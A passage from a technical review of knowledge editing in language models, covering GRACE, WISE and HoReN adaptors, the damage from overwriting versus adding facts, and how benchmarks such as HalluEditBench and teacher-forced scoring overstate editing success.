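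Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* that any method that changes a fixed set of weights can hold only a limited number of new facts, and that each change adds to the interference. Their alternative leaves the original weights alone and adds a single neuron to one layer. A second network generates that neuron's weights afresh for each question, and a filter sets them to zero if the question doesn't seem to concern an edited fact. The number of corrections then depends on how well the filter recognises questions about edited facts, rather than on the free space in W.

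## How do key-value adaptors such as GRACE fix errors one at a time?

Corrections can also be kept outside the model's weights. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) freeze the model and store corrections in a table attached to one of its layers. GRACE stands for General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing, and an adaptor is a small module added to a trained model.

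GRACE is designed for a model that people are already using. When someone notices a wrong answer and supplies the right one, GRACE fixes that error before the next one arrives, using only that question and answer. Many earlier editors also needed rewordings of the question or samples of the original training data, which developers often keep private. Because GRACE is meant for lifelong editing, each fix also has to keep working after the hundreds or thousands that follow.

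### Keys, values and radii

Each entry in GRACE's table, called a codebook, has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the chosen layer when the model read the question it got wrong. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE adjusts it for up to 100 steps to make the model give the right answer. The radius sets how close another question's vector must be to the key for the layer to output the value.

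When a question arrives, GRACE finds the key nearest to the question's vector. If the distance is less than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer calculates its output as usual. In GPT-style models, the value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

The codebook changes only when someone reports an error. The change depends on the distance d to the nearest key, that key's radius ε, and the radius ε₀ that new entries start with.

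1. If the codebook is empty or d is greater than ε + ε₀, GRACE adds an entry with the radius ε₀.
2. If d is smaller and the nearest entry has the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius and adds nothing.
3. If d is smaller and the nearest entry has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to d/2.

ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so every question about Marie Curie shares one key. A GRACE key comes from a particular question, so two facts about her can have separate entries. But two wordings of the same question also produce different vectors, so a correction made for one wording applies to the other only if the key's radius is large enough.

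### Three errors on a line

Suppose each vector is a single number, so that questions are points on a line, and new entries start with a radius of 1.

The first error is at 0, and the right answer is A. GRACE adds a key at 0 with a radius of 1 and trains a value that produces A.

The second error is at 1.5, and the right answer is again A. The point lies outside the first radius, but 1.5 is less than 1 + 1, so GRACE widens the first radius instead of adding a key. The radius grows to 2 in the published pseudocode, but only enough to cover the new point in the paper's prose. Either way, the question at 1.5 now uses the value for A.

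The third error is at 1.2, where the right answer is B. This point is inside the widened radius, so the model answered A. GRACE adds a key at 1.2 and gives both keys a radius of 0.6, half the distance between them.

| Question | Nearest key | Distance | Radius | Model's answer | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | A | A |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | B | B |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | B | A |

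The third fix has undone the second. The question at 1.5 never got its own key, so GRACE has no record that its answer should be A. If someone reports the error again, GRACE adds a key at 1.5 and sets the radius of that key and the one at 1.2 to 0.15. All three questions then get the right answer.

Widening the radius may have caused the third error. If the unedited model had correctly answered B at 1.2, the larger radius would have replaced that answer with A. So an adaptor can turn a correct answer into a wrong one even though the model's weights are frozen.

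The rules also fail when the answer to one question changes twice. The second correction has the same key as the first, so d is zero and both radii become zero. No distance is less than zero, so neither value applies and the model gives its original answer again. A working system would need an exception for this case, such as replacing the old entry.

### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, all small by current standards. T5, with 60 million parameters, answered zsRE questions. BERT, with 110 million, sorted US Supreme Court opinions by topic. Some of its training labels followed a different scheme from the one used for the later cases it had to sort. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, had to learn sentences from Wikipedia biographies to replace ones GPT-3 had made up.

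| Model | Edits | Keys | Original test data, before and after | Edited data, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 (word overlap with the right answer) | 1,000 | 137 | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.31, 0.96 |
| BERT (accuracy) | 381 | 252 | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.55, 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL (perplexity, lower is better) | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98, 15.84 | 132.7, 7.14 |

Ordinary training on the same errors did much more damage. It lowered T5's score on its original test data to 0.56 and raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on general web text from 16 to 1,449.

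GRACE needed so few keys for T5 because the 1,000 edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, and nearby questions with the same answer can share a key. The score of 0.96 therefore covers wordings already used in the edits. For the biographies, where each edit had its own sentence as the answer, GRACE needed almost one key per edit.

BERT's accuracy on its original data fell by 18 percentage points even though its weights hadn't changed, so the radii must have captured many opinions that BERT had been classifying correctly. It also got 18% of the edited opinions wrong at the end. Splits like the one in the example could have caused some of these errors, but the experiments don't measure how many.

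The tests on T5 and BERT used the models' own errors, which makes them more realistic than the counterfactual edits in CounterFact. The invented sentences used to test GPT-2 XL came from another model. None of the tests checked whether a model gave the same wrong answer consistently, so they don't show whether false beliefs were harder to fix than gaps in knowledge.

### When the question changes its wording

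Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested GRACE on 1,000 questions with ten wordings each, using half of the wordings for edits and holding back the rest. T5's score on the unseen wordings rose as GRACE made 3,000 edits. The results were best with the codebook in the middle of the model and with a larger initial radius, but a larger radius also affected more unrelated questions. In a run with 1,000 inputs and a very small radius, GRACE used 547 keys, and 60% of the unseen wordings eventually fell within some key's radius. The model answered most of these correctly, so the difficulty was in triggering the stored values.

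In later tests that supplied only one wording per fact, GRACE did far worse on rewordings. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of answer tokens that were right when GRACE edited Llama-2-7B. The share for the edited wording was 0.99 after one edit and 0.93 after 1,000, but for rewordings it was only 0.36 and 0.08. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reported scores of 0.01 to 0.06 for rewordings in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Even these low scores may include tokens that the unedited models already got right.

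These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to GRACE. The HoReN tests used an initial radius of 1 throughout and put GRACE's codebook in a late layer (layer 29 of 32 in the Llama models). Late layers had already generalised poorly in the original GRACE experiments, at least in T5. An earlier layer or a larger radius might have helped, though a larger radius would have risked changing unrelated answers.

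### WISE: a second copy of the matrix

WISE replaces the separate entries with a second copy of one layer's value matrix, the matrix that turns keys into values. Training on corrections changes only this copy. For each question, WISE calculates how much the copy's output differs from the original's:

score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

Here a is the vector entering the matrix, W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited copy. Training raises the score for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones, so it needs examples of unrelated questions, which GRACE does not need. WISE uses the copy if the score is above the lowest score any edited question has received, and otherwise uses the original.

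WISE limits interference between corrections by dividing them into groups, using each group to change a different random portion of the weights, and then merging the results. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, WISE scored 0.72 on rewordings after 1,000 edits, nine times GRACE's score. But WISE's score on the edited wordings had fallen from 0.98 to 0.77. Its corrections share one matrix, so they can still damage one another, whereas GRACE keeps each value separate.

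### HoReN: matching by direction

HoReN uses GRACE's codebook but compares questions differently. Suppose the edited question has the vector (3, 4) and a rewording has (6, 8). The distance between them is 5, so GRACE with a radius of 1 would miss the rewording. But the vectors point in the same direction, since dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). HoReN compares directions using the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, HoReN applies a stored value if the cosine exceeds 0.85.

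Before making this comparison, HoReN moves the question's vector q slightly towards the stored keys:

q(new) = normalise(0.9q + 0.1m)

Here m is an average of the keys, weighted heavily towards those most similar to q and scaled to length 1. If a single key dominates the average, this step raises a cosine of 0.83 to 0.86, which is enough to trigger the correction. An unrelated question is about equally far from all the keys, so the step should barely affect it.

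After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE's distance rule scored 0.07 on rewordings, matching by direction alone scored 0.33, and direction with the extra step scored 0.93. A looser threshold might have produced part of the last gain without the extra step. With one dominant key, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82, and Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in this comparison.

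### Other adaptors from 2026

Some adaptors give each group of corrections its own LoRA module, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. In MELO, one such adaptor, each group has a centre that moves as new edits arrive. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) found that moving the centres more often caused more questions to retrieve a different module from the one that had learned their correction, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited data. This resembles the example on the line, where a later edit redirected an earlier question to the wrong value. The paper proposes a method that stops updating components like these centres during later edits.

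Memory is another constraint. In Llama-3.1-8B, HoReN's values take about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits, and its keys roughly double that total. WISE's copy takes a fixed 59 million. *LadderEdit* (2026) proposes a compromise between storage that grows with every edit and a fixed memory in which edits compete. Its method keeps a separate LoRA-style update for each correction and compresses it if the compressed version still passes a check on the edited question, related prompts and unrelated knowledge.

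### From ten thousand edits to half a million

Fang and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B with several methods. The first two scores below are the share of answer tokens that were right, and the third is the share that editing left unchanged. UltraEdit, like AlphaEdit, changes the original weights.

| Method | Edited wording | Rewording | Unrelated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
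| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

HoReN still scored at least 0.89 on all three measures after 50,000 edits, but it slows the model down. After 1,000 edits, a query took about 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE and 30 with WISE or AlphaEdit. Hartvigsen and colleagues had measured a slowdown of only 32% for GRACE on T5.

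The unrelated questions in zsRE are easy to tell apart from the edited ones. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark that tests neighbouring facts with similar subjects and relations. After 3,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B, HoReN scored 0.99 on the edited wordings and 0.75 on rewordings, but only 0.63 on neighbouring facts. More than a third of the tokens in the answers about neighbouring facts had changed, so matching by direction still confuses questions that are close in meaning.

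WikiBigEdit is also much larger than earlier benchmarks, with 506,035 question-answer pairs drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The five models Thede and colleagues tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed about 82% of the questions before editing. These failures involve new facts, changed facts and obscure older ones, so the figure doesn't separate missing knowledge from false beliefs.

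On Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates. Thede and colleagues didn't test GRACE. In a smaller HoReN test, with 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRACE scored 0.63 on the edited wordings and 0.07 on rewordings.

Simple retrieval did much better than the editing methods. Thede and colleagues stored every question with its answer, used a separate language model to find the two stored questions closest in meaning to the new one, and put them in the prompt with their answers. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original wordings, 79% on rewordings and 66% on questions written in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Answering took at most twice as long. Ordinary training with LoRA modules, merged after each batch, also beat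 the editing methods in the long run and is an alternative where retrieval is too slow.

Retrieval and GRACE both look up the nearest stored question. But retrieval uses a separate model built to place sentences with similar meanings close together, and GRACE's layer wasn't built for that. This probably explains much of the difference in how they handle reworded questions. HoReN narrows the gap, but the two studies used different models, numbers of edits and scoring methods, so their results don't show whether HoReN or retrieval is better.

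With retrieval, accuracy on rewordings of older facts declined as the store grew, because similar but irrelevant entries interfered. Retrieval also barely helped with questions that combine two facts, such as who makes the product that podcasts are named after. Such questions don't name the linking item, here the iPod, so the search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. Even when it found both, the models rarely combined them.

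### Overriding a belief

GRACE overrides a false belief without removing it. The model still uses the weights that produced the wrong answer whenever a question falls outside every radius. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to models that answer questions about medical images, where it could be serious if an old error returned.

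A missed trigger is likely to mislead users more when the model holds a false belief than when it has a knowledge gap. A refusal or inconsistent replies may alert someone to a gap, but a model with a false belief repeats the same wrong answer as consistently as before. Suppose someone tests a patched model with KScope's 20 rewordings, collecting five replies to each, and the patch works on only one rewording. Up to 95 of the 100 replies could still give the old answer, and KScope would return "consistent wrong". A test that used only the edited wording would show complete success.

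ROME may not erase the old belief either, but its edits take effect wherever the model computes a similar key for the subject's name, so they depend much less than GRACE's on the rest of the question. GRACE's edits apply more narrowly, which leaves most other answers unchanged.

When the patch does trigger, the correction doesn't have to compete with the model's old answer, as a text in the prompt does, because the stored value has already been trained toward the right answer. That training can fall short. In the HoReN tests on Qwen-SEA-LION, a 32-billion-parameter model, GRACE scored only 0.41 to 0.46 on the edited wordings themselves for up to 10,000 edits. HoReN reached 1.00 with the same model and layer, so the belief could be corrected.

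An override is also easy to reverse if it turns out to be wrong, because deleting its entry removes its effect without changing the weights. However, each entry fixes only the answers to questions that trigger it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID would not update its answer about the second-to-last one. They present GRACE partly as a way to make urgent fixes between larger rounds of retraining, which could then change the belief in the weights.

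## Does overwriting a fact do more damage than adding one?

ROME's formula leaves open whether correcting a false belief disturbs a model more than filling a gap. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, to compare contradicting what a model had learned with adding to it. Contradicting did far more damage. But the models were small and old, and none of the contradictions replaced an error with the truth.

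### New facts and contradictions

Clemente and colleagues first trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts. In one condition, the models then learned 1,000 new facts. In the other, they learned 1,000 new facts and then 1,000 statements contradicting those new facts. For example, a model that had learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French might then learn that it is English. Finally, the researchers checked how many of the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the updates, the models still got right.

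The smallest GPT-2 kept about 93% of the old facts after ordinary fine-tuning on new ones, but only 18% after fine-tuning on contradictory ones. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, showed the same contrast, whether the researchers trained all the weights or only LoRA modules.

Several differences between the conditions could account for part of this gap. The contradictions came after an extra round of training, although one round of new facts had caused a drop of only about 7 percentage points. Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many epochs (passes through the data) to learn the contradictions, and longer training can do more damage. With LoRA, however, both conditions had the same training settings, and the contradictions still did much more damage even though the models learned fewer of them.

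The standard training rule suggests why contradictions take longer to learn. At each step, it pushes the score of every possible answer by the difference between the desired probability and the current one. If a model considers 365 birthdays equally likely, nearly all of the push goes into raising the right one, and the total size of the push is about 1. If the model is almost certain of a wrong date, training raises the right date and lowers the wrong one, which makes the push about 1.4 times as large. The difference per step is modest, so the extra steps probably matter more.

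The damage didn't grow steadily with the number of contradictions. Full fine-tuning on 100 of them left the smallest GPT-2 with 24% of its old facts, but fine-tuning on ten left it with 11%. This suggests that training repeatedly on a handful of statements is harmful in itself. Measuring how much of the harm comes from contradiction would require training the model on ten new facts in the same way, but Clemente and colleagues used these small sets only for contradictions.

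Another limitation is that the 2,000 tracked facts are a small part of the knowledge stored in larger models such as GPT-2 XL, so new facts could damage the rest without affecting the score. Clemente and colleagues themselves call GPT-2 XL's good retention "deceptive".

### Choosing which neurons to change

If old facts depend on certain neurons, training might spare those facts by changing only other neurons. To test this, Clemente and colleagues recorded how strongly earlier training had acted on each neuron, then froze all but a chosen group. They call the least-used neurons "plastic" and the most-used ones "stubborn". "Candidate" neurons are those that the new statements would change most, and "specific" neurons are the strongest candidates outside the stubborn group.

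When the smallest GPT-2 was taught new facts, training only plastic neurons preserved more than 98% of the old ones, but it took more neurons to learn the new ones. Training specific neurons gave the best balance between learning and retention.

No choice of neurons solved the problem for contradictions. Each cell below gives the percentage of old facts the smallest GPT-2 kept, followed by the percentage of contradictions it learned. The middle five rows each show results from training 8,000 neurons.

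| What changed | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| Plastic neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| Stubborn neurons | 62.2 / 97.2 | 53.0 / 93.6 | 20.0 / 99.5 |
| Candidate neurons | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| Specific neurons | 63.8 / 96.4 | 53.1 / 76.0 | 24.0 / 99.3 |
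| Random neurons | 82.7 / 38.0 | 50.8 / 19.3 | 19.4 / 66.3 |
| ROME edit | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT edit | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

Clemente and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 10 to 100 contradictions push accuracy on unrelated facts below 60%. With 100 contradictions, accuracy fell below 60% in every fine-tuning run in the table, although a run that trained only 4,000 plastic neurons kept 76% of the old facts and learned none of the contradictions. With ten contradictions, retention depended on which neurons they trained. In a further run with 20,000 random neurons, the model learned 94% of the ten contradictions and kept 69% of the old facts.

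Updating only plastic neurons, which earlier training had hardly changed, preserved the old facts mostly when the model failed to learn the contradictions. With 20,000 plastic neurons, the model learned nearly all of the 1,000 contradictions but kept only 8% of the old facts, fewer than with full fine-tuning. Neurons that earlier training hardly changed can evidently still affect many answers.

The ROME and MEMIT rows are harder to interpret. MEMIT failed to insert even ten contradictions, although Meng and colleagues had used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J with almost complete success. Their test was easier, because the new answer only had to score higher than the old one, but the gap is so large that MEMIT's settings may have been poorly suited to the model Clemente and colleagues used. High retention after a failed edit is weak evidence of how much damage a successful one would do. Clemente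 and colleagues also tested ROME and MEMIT only on contradictions, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding facts with either method would have been safer.

### Recognising a contradiction before training

If contradictions are riskier, it would help to identify them before training. Clemente and colleagues built simple classifiers that label a statement as familiar, novel or contradicting. They ran each statement through the model and, without updating the model, calculated the gradients, which show how training on the statement would change it. The classifiers received seven statistics, such as the mean and the quartiles, for the activity and gradients in each layer.

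The best classifier was right 99.5% of the time when GPT-2 had just learned the familiar facts by fine-tuning, and 94.7% of the time when it had learned them in its original training. Using only the model's output probabilities raised the second figure to 98%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The novel statements may have been too easy to spot, because another language model wrote them about imaginary people and places, as in "Lorien Ilithar was born amidst the Elvish". A classifier could learn to recognise odd names instead of missing knowledge. But if it identified every novel statement this way and made all its mistakes on the other two classes, an overall accuracy of 94.7% would still mean about 92% accuracy on those two.

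A statement is "contradicting" here if it disagrees with what the model has learned, whether or not the statement is true. A true correction of a false belief should therefore count as contradicting, while a true statement that fills a gap in the model's knowledge should count as novel. Clemente and colleagues didn't test true corrections, and a classifier trained only on false contradictions might instead detect signs that a statement is implausible.

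### How far the damage spreads

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, examined which other facts a model gets wrong after it learns something that contradicts what it knew. They built a network of 432,562 facts, checked against the online database Wikidata, and linked two facts if they shared a person, place or thing. "The capital of France is Paris" is one link from "The Louvre is in Paris" and two links from a fact about the Louvre's architect.

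For each test, they replaced one true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They trained LoRA modules on 150 questions and answers about the false fact, mixed with 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They then asked about up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, using only questions the model had answered correctly before training. The flip rate is the share of these questions that the model got wrong after training.

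Across all distances, the flip rate ranged from 21% in Gemma-4-31B to 52% in Qwen3.5-9B. These models are much newer and mostly larger than GPT-2, so severe damage from contradictions isn't limited to old models. In separate runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 94% at one link, 80% at two and 75% at five. Zhang and colleagues describe this as errors propagating through connected facts, but a rate that falls so little with distance could also mean that the update damaged the model's factual recall in general. Another of their tests supports the second explanation, because after 100 CounterFact updates at once, Qwen3.5-9B got 90% of its previously correct answers wrong, even on questions that shared no names with the updates.

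In this study, a fact's popularity is the number of facts in the network with the same answer. "United States" is the most popular answer. In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the updated fact was obscure. Similar names didn't explain which facts flipped.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal pathways with other facts. Lucky guesses could also contribute. A model that doesn't know which country a company is from may say "United States" by default and be right. The fact then counts as known, although almost any change to the model's default answers would make it get the fact wrong.

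It is less clear that updating a popular fact does wider damage than updating a rare one. The effect was noisier in the other models than in Qwen3.5-9B. But in the separate runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the average flip rate was higher after updates to rare facts (85%) than to popular ones (80%). Each group contained only ten updates, so this difference may also be due to chance.

One way to limit the damage from an update is to penalise the model for changing its answers to a few unrelated questions. Using 100 questions with popular answers reduced Qwen3.5-9B's average flip rate from 80% to 68%, while using randomly chosen questions reduced it to 75%. Most of the damage remained in both cases. Every update in the study replaced an existing fact with a false one, so the results measure the damage from overwriting but don't show that adding a fact does less.

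### Adding facts also has a cost

Work on fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts makes it doubtful that adding a fact is as harmless as the 93% retention in GPT-2 suggests. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google model, answered questions about them. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten prompts, counting its most probable reply and 16 random samples for each prompt.

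The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, after five to ten epochs, it had learned few of the unknown facts and its other knowledge was almost intact. When it trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on separate, well-known facts fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% after 50 epochs. After equally long training on well-known facts, its accuracy was 98%, so the length of training can't explain the fall.

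The damage also reached different kinds of question. For instance, learning unknown answers about where places are could make the model less accurate about who founded a company. In another test, with half known and half unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered held steady during long training, although it declined to answer over 40% of the questions. Learning specific new answers therefore seems to do more harm than training on unfamiliar questions.

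However, "unknown" here includes false beliefs as well as gaps, so some of these updates must have overwritten an existing answer. The experiment doesn't show whether those updates did more damage than the ones that filled gaps.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models on invented people, so the models can't have earlier beliefs about them. Training on new individuals quickly damaged the models' knowledge of the old ones, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this.

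### Learning twenty facts in a row

How a model learns its later facts can matter as much as how many there are. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. They trained it on each fact using either the same statement in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

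After the model had trained on the twentieth fact, the researchers asked it new questions about the first nineteen. It answered 1% correctly if it had trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the results were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the training method for each stage separately. When the model learned the ten later facts from repeated statements, it correctly answered 8–9% of the questions about the original fact, however it had learned that fact. When it learned them from varied examples, it correctly answered 44–48%. The damage therefore depended on how the model learned the later facts, rather than on how thoroughly it had learned the original one. Repeating one sentence also changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied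 examples, so smaller weight changes may explain part of the benefit.

These facts are a poor example of pure addition, because most of them conflict with general knowledge. One is "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". The model can't have had a belief about Zorvathine, but it had probably learned that metals melt when heated. Because of this conflict, which O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, the poor retention doesn't reliably show how much damage adding a fact does.

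### Lost or only hidden?

A model that answers wrongly after an update may still hold the old fact. In the repeated-statement runs, O'Neill and colleagues examined earlier facts on which the model now failed every question. The original statement of such a fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so the newer training may have been interfering with the recall of facts that the weights still held.

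Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism for this. Questions about different facts share some internal structure, so training on new facts can raise the scores of all the new answers at once, even for old questions. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 8, the best competing old answer scores 5, and the best new answer scores 4. If training adds 6 to every new answer, the best one rises to 10 and beats the right answer. The right answer still outscores its old competitor, so subtracting 6 from every new answer gives it the top score again.

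Researchers tested this by teaching facts about invented people to OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. None of the new answers started with the same token as the old answers the researchers were tracking. Recall of the old facts collapsed while the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. The model never saw the old facts again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that had survived.

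Recall of the old facts did not recover when the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues think the shared shift stayed useful to the model in this case because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases. The slow later decline seems to be real loss, because it comes from changes specific to each fact.

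Contradictions may also hide old facts without erasing them. When Clemente and colleagues trained 8,000 plastic neurons in the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 contradictions, the model learned 28% of them and kept 22% of its old facts. That loss could have been an early collapse of this kind. But full fine-tuning taught the model 99% of the contradictions and left it with even fewer old facts, so learning the new facts more thoroughly didn't bring the old ones back. Nobody appears to have tried removing the shared part of those updates.

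### Where the asymmetry holds

The evidence that overwriting does more damage than adding comes from fine-tuning three GPT models on about 1,000 statements at a time. The difference in those experiments is too large to dismiss. Studies of unknown and invented facts show that adding can also be destructive, especially after long or repetitive training, but none of them include a matching set of facts that contradict what the model already believes.

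It is also unclear whether the result applies to a false belief from a model's original training. The contradictions in the GPT experiments replaced facts that the model had learned recently. An error that appeared many times in the original training data might be harder to overwrite, but a true correction may be easier to learn because it fits the rest of what the model knows.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested something closer to real corrections by updating Qwen3-8B with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. With one method, in which the model partly learns from its own earlier answers, the score on facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Replacing outdated facts can therefore also do damage, but the experiment didn't compare this with adding purely new facts.

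Research on model editing has hardly tested whether overwriting a fact does more damage than adding one. Most evaluations of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use edits that replace one answer with another, and evaluations that use real questions tend to mix facts the model has wrong with facts it doesn't know. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that other facts hardly use, which should limit the damage from both kinds of edit but not make them equally damaging.

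There is less reason to expect overwriting a fact to do more damage than adding one in GRACE, because its rules for creating an entry don't depend on how firmly the model held its old answer. Its side effects depend mainly on how many other questions fall within an entry's radius, and that number should be about the same whether the entry corrects a false belief or fills a gap.

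## Do edits correct real errors, and does the model then act on the correction?

Standard tests of model editing don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. Correcting a real error is harder than passing such a test, because the edit has to change an answer the model actually gets wrong, and the model then has to use the new answer when it writes freely, reasons about something else or faces an objection. Model editing does much worse on newer tests of these abilities than it did in the original papers.

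### Questions the model could already answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, scored Llama2-7B on three popular sets of test edits before and after editing. In the table, FT-L and FT-M are two forms of fine-tuning on the new fact, and FT-L limits how much the weights can change.

| Correct answers | WikiData (recent facts) | zsRE | WikiBio |
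| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 47.4% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
| After ROME | 97.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| After MEMIT | 97.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| After FT-L | 56.3% | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| After FT-M | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An editor that did nothing would score between 37% and 61% on these tests. The share of wrong answers that an edit repairs is a fairer measure, and we can calculate a lower limit for it from the table. On zsRE, 62.5% of the answers were wrong before editing. Even if every right answer stayed right, ROME must have repaired at least 59.4 of those 62.5 percentage points, or 95% of the errors. The same calculation for FT-L gives a lower limit of only 26%, about half its raw score.

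Easy questions inflate a weak editor's score a lot but barely change a strong editor's, so they can't explain why ROME, MEMIT and FT-M score close to 100%.

### A test built from each model's own errors

Huang and colleagues then built HalluEditBench, a benchmark in which every edit targets a fact the model got wrong. They took 143,557 facts from Wikidata and dropped those with several right answers, such as which countries have diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the rest into questions for Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and kept the ones each model got wrong, between 12,619 and 14,366 per model. The final tests use about 2,000 of these errors for each model.

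The score before editing is zero by design, and the scores after editing were far from perfect. FT-M, which had reached 100% on the older sets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral, and MEMIT's score fell similarly. Across the three models, the order from least to most effective was roughly FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, stating the fact in the prompt, and GRACE, the last two of which leave the original weights unchanged.

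The ranking changed when the researchers tested the same fact with reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. GRACE did worse than the unedited model on every type of question. One possible reason is that its stored value, once triggered, produces the words of the new answer even when the question calls for "yes" or a letter. Only putting the fact in the prompt clearly improved results. The other methods improved them slightly or made them worse.

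The unedited models had already answered some of these variants correctly, so some of the hallucinations in HalluEditBench depend on wording, like the HK+ errors that Simhi and colleagues studied. The rest include both guesses and false beliefs, because Huang and colleagues selected questions by whether the model's answer was wrong, not by how consistently the model gave it.

They also told the edited models, up to ten times in a row, that the corrected answer was wrong, and counted how often the models still confirmed it. Edits by ROME and MEMIT resisted these objections well in Llama3-8B and Mistral, but in Llama2-7B the confirmation rate fell quickly for every method. GRACE and putting the fact in the prompt, the two best methods on the plain question, both did poorly on this test. GRACE's result is unsurprising, since an objection is a new prompt whose vector may lie outside the stored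 radius. The test counts "Yes" replies, so a model that tends to agree with any question would wrongly appear to stand by the correction.

### How the usual test helps the model

The scoring method explains much of the gap between the old and new results. The usual test uses teacher forcing, which means the software supplies the right answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would have begun with "Marie". The test marks that token wrong but supplies "Wilhelm" anyway, which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The test also stops where the right answer stops, so the model can't go on to contradict it.

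*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored the same edits with both the usual test and one in which the model writes its own answer. Each edit went into a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, so damage from earlier edits can't have affected the results.

| Method | zsRE, usual / realistic | CounterFact, usual / realistic | QAEdit, usual / realistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 96.4 / 74.1 | 99.6 / 83.6 | 95.5 / 58.5 |
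| MEMIT | 95.0 / 68.5 | 99.7 / 79.7 | 92.9 / 55.2 |
| FT-M | 100 / 56.2 | 100 / 86.7 | 100 / 61.1 |

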